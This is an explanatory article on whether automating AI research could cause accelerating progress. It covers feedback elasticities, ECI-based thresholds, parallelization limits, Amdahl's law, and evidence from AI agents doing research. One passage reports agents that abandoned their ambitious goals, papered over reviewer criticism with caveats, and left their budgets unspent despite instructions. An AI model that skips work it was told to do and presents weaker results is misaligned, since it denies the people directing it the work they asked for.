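Suppose φ is 0.4, a 1% improvement in algorithms raises a measure of capability by 2%, and a 1% rise in that measure speeds up discovery by 0.4%. The total is 0.4 + 2 × 0.4, or 1.2, so progress accelerates. If more capable AI sped up discovery only half as much, the total would be 0.8, so progress would slow down unless the company added chips or staff.

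Full automation therefore does not guarantee an intelligence explosion, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" start one. If the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough, even a fully automated company would make slower and slower progress.

### How strong is the feedback now?

To compare this condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues combine people, experimental compute and AI labour into a single measure of research effort. The condition then becomes

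r × (elasticity of research effort to capability) × (elasticity of capability to A) > 1

They use the ECI to measure capability and fill in the numbers as follows:

1. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1. To sustain its pace, a doubling of A therefore has to double research effort.
2. The ECI rises by about 6.5 points when effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), which is 4.5 points for each doubling.
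3. Those 4.5 points have to double research effort, so each point has to add 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. By this calculation, progress would keep accelerating on its own if switching to the newer model made Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

The actual gain seems to have been smaller. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not yet shown that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. If the whole gain came from those 16 points, each point raised productivity by 9%.

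Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and METR's own survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, or only 2% to 4% a point when spread over 16 points. AI that speeds up people's work also doesn't add experimental compute. Pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing models, by one estimate. If labour likewise has a weight of one-third in research effort, and the elasticity of substitution is 1, a fourfold rise in labour raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or 3% a point.

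But an average since early 2025 may hide a recent rise. If productivity grew to 1.5 times its starting level over the first eight points and to four times that starting level over the next eight, each of the later points added about 13%. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

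The 15% threshold is uncertain too, because it depends on r, and r depends on how fast algorithms improve. If research effort triples each year, the published rates of algorithmic progress give these thresholds:

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | r | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.6 | 24% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 5-fold | 1.5 | 11% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

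With Ho's guess of tenfold a year, the threshold falls below the 9% estimate and the conclusion reverses. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started below 1%, since it can't exceed 100%, and OpenAI did not give its current level. If AI labour is now a large part of research effort, that effort is growing much faster than threefold a year.

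Cunningham and colleagues also suggest using spending to estimate the gain. If companies divide their budgets efficiently, the gain in research effort per ECI point equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by a number that compares the value of smarter AI with that of more AI. They put this number at 0.15 to 0.3, based on older studies of different tasks. Even at 0.3, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold. At 0.15, the whole budget would not quite be enough.

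The METR note describes the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft, and says the evidence cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. In August 2025, METR asked forecasters how likely it was that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions).

The calibration also assumes that new algorithms work equally well at every scale. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme alternative, in which better algorithms help only if a developer has enough training compute to use them. Automated research could then produce algorithms that make no difference until the developer buys more chips. They add that AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips might avoid this limit by looking for methods that suit small training runs. Developers may have found methods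 that suit large runs because they expected to have large runs.

### Revenue and better chips

The analysis so far assumes a fixed stock of chips, but more capable AI can also earn money to buy more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two kinds of feedback: research in each sector of the economy makes research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the two together overcome diminishing returns.

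In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and just 5% of tasks in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation advances fast enough. The simulation is consistent with the 9% estimate because it starts from fully automated software research, whereas the estimate applies to a time when people still direct most of the work.

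Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds for three ways AI could sustain its own acceleration: better algorithms, better hardware and more hardware.

| What AI improves | Chance that this alone sustains acceleration |
|---|---|
| Software | About 50% |
| Chip technology | About 65% |
| Chip production | About 80% |

These odds are judgements rather than measurements. Forethought thinks acceleration is even more likely if all three work together. But a company can use a better algorithm as soon as it has trained a model with it, while new chips and factories take much longer. Cunningham and colleagues focus on software partly because they expect feedback through the wider economy to be slower.

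At individual companies, more capable AI systems already bring in revenue that helps pay for chips. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but most of their spending still depends on outside investment, so this feedback from capability to chip purchases is sensitive to investors' expectations. Research spending may also grow so large that the economy cannot support further increases.

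### Limits on working in parallel

Once chips supply the labour, a company could have more AI researchers than it can usefully employ. The law of idea production allows for some duplicated work through λ, but it sets no limit on how fast a large enough team can make progress. If λ is 0.5, 10,000 times as many researchers make progress 100 times as fast.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers it implausible that adding researchers could speed up progress without limit. He imagines engineers trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Better tools could shorten the process. For example, an accurate simulator of the production line would let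 engineers test many changes at once.

Trammell therefore adds what he calls *parallelization technology*, the tools and methods that let researchers divide up their work and combine the results. Research is then limited by the number of researchers or the number who can usefully work at once, whichever is smaller. If a company has 100,000 AI researchers but can coordinate only 5,000, the other 95,000 add nothing.

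AI research has two limits of this kind. The first is that training proceeds in steps that depend on one another, so more chips let a company run more experiments at once but can't make each one arbitrarily short. The second is that AI systems doing research have to avoid repeating one another's work and learn from one another's results. Trammell expects them to coordinate much more easily than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and records immediately. That could bring a large gain all at once. But identical copies tend to share biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

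Suppose r is high enough for an explosion in the usual model. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of AI research labour, the explosion still happens. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the algorithms, the explosion takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

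So an r above 1 is necessary but no longer sufficient for an explosion on fixed inputs. Nobody has measured how fast parallelization technology improves. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT training, and seeing when extra agents stop helping. He also notes that AI could speed up research in ways that don't depend on adding more researchers, for instance if each AI researcher developed better judgement.

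### What AI has contributed so far

AI agents have done best when they had a fixed goal and an automatic way to score their attempts. Google DeepMind says its AlphaEvolve system, which uses language models to propose changes to programs and then tests them, cut the training time of the company's Gemini models by 1%.

Gains are much larger on smaller problems. Anthropic asks each model it releases to speed up code that trains a small AI system. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

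A company can't expect a 52-fold gain in its main training runs, because its engineers have already worked hard on that code. If a run uses 35% of its chips' peak speed, perfect code could make it at most 2.9 times as fast, unless it also reduced the number of operations. Cunningham and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why research by AI systems might bring a temporary growth spurt. AI can improve some parts of training very quickly, but parts already close to their limit can't improve much more.

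The NanoGPT speedrun provides evidence from outside the large companies. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, note that Prime Intellect reported agents beating its human baseline. METR compared what agents and people achieve for the same amount of money. It estimated from interviews with contributors that each 1% speedup costs roughly $2,500 in human labour. Agents found their first improvements cheaply but largely stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars per run. Beyond that, paying people brought larger gains. Cunningham and colleagues see this as evidence that more compute for AI agents currently adds little once they have found the easy improvements.

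Anthropic also gave agents the more open problem of training a strong model well using only a weaker model's supervision. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

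Anthropic's data on its own staff show how widely they use AI, though not how much faster research has become:

| Measure | Result | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026 | Measures quantity, so it almost certainly overstates productivity |
| Output that research staff say they produce with AI | 4 times as much (median of 130 people, March 2026) | Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower |
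| Cases where the AI's suggested next step beat the researcher's | 64% in April 2026, up from 51% in November 2025 | Covers only moments when the researcher had taken a detour, and another Claude model judged the answers |
| Research and development work that Claude "leads" | 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February | Measures who does the work, not how fast it goes |

The last measure uses a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a task if it can do most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports that more than 90% of the work involved at least close collaboration between Claude and people, and that no area Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to internal data comparable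 to what its own employees get. This may soon allow outsiders to check such claims.

OpenAI's evidence is thinner. In July 2026 it said that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that this claim does not appear in the 81-page system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks.

Success on problems with a fixed score is also weak evidence of success in research where nobody knows in advance what a good answer looks like. Kirgis and colleagues tested an agent on this kind of research, using two papers that researchers had submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet published. They gave the agent each paper's research question, six days, $3,000 for running the model, web access, and chips for experiments. The original researchers then reviewed the results as they would any conference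 submission.

The agents did all of the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions close to those in the original papers, then gave up on their most ambitious goals within ten hours, after testing them on small or artificial datasets. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. They also left more than half of the money for running the model unspent, despite instructions to use it.

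The agents used Claude Opus 4.8, and a repeat of one test with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on more papers. Still, the unspent budgets suggest that the agents needed better research taste in these attempts rather than more compute.

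Anthropic argues that most progress doesn't need rare insights. Ideas such as the Transformer come years apart, and in between researchers mostly scale something up, find out what breaks and fix it, which Claude does well. If that is right, AI could greatly speed up algorithmic progress before its research taste improves. But the Transformer accounts for most of the gain in the MIT reconstruction, so automating only the routine work could miss the largest advances.

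### From faster coding to faster progress

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, five for writing code and five for waiting while experiments run. If AI makes the coding instant, the project still takes five weeks, so infinitely fast coding only doubles the pace. *Amdahl's law* gives the general formula. If a share p of the time becomes s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

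1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

| Share of time that AI speeds up | AI makes it 4 times as fast | 8 times | 52 times | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 75% | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 90% | 3.1 | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10 |

When AI speeds up half of the work, making that half 52 times as fast instead of 8 times raises the overall pace by only 10%. Anthropic has already met this limit. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude now produces code so quickly that human review has become the constraint.

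The same arithmetic applies to algorithms. If two parts of training each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them, even an infinite improvement to that part only doubles overall efficiency. Further progress then depends on the other part.

Amdahl's law assumes that the rest of the work stays the same, but it may not. While one experiment runs, a researcher with AI help can prepare several others, so the company can test more ideas in the same time if it has enough chips. AI can also make the experiments themselves run faster. In the ten-week project, instant coding and experiments that run twice as fast would cut the total to two and a half weeks. Automated code review could ease the other constraint. Anthropic estimates that an AI reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

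Faster research also speeds up only part of AI progress. Suppose algorithms improve threefold a year and training compute grows fivefold, so effective compute grows fifteenfold. AI then makes coding, which takes half of researchers' time, four times as fast. By Amdahl's law, algorithmic progress becomes 1.6 times as fast on a log scale, so algorithms improve 5.8-fold a year. Effective compute then grows 29-fold, which is only 24% faster on a log scale. Even with instant coding, it would grow only 41% faster on that scale, unless AI also helped the company get more chips or make better use of those it has.
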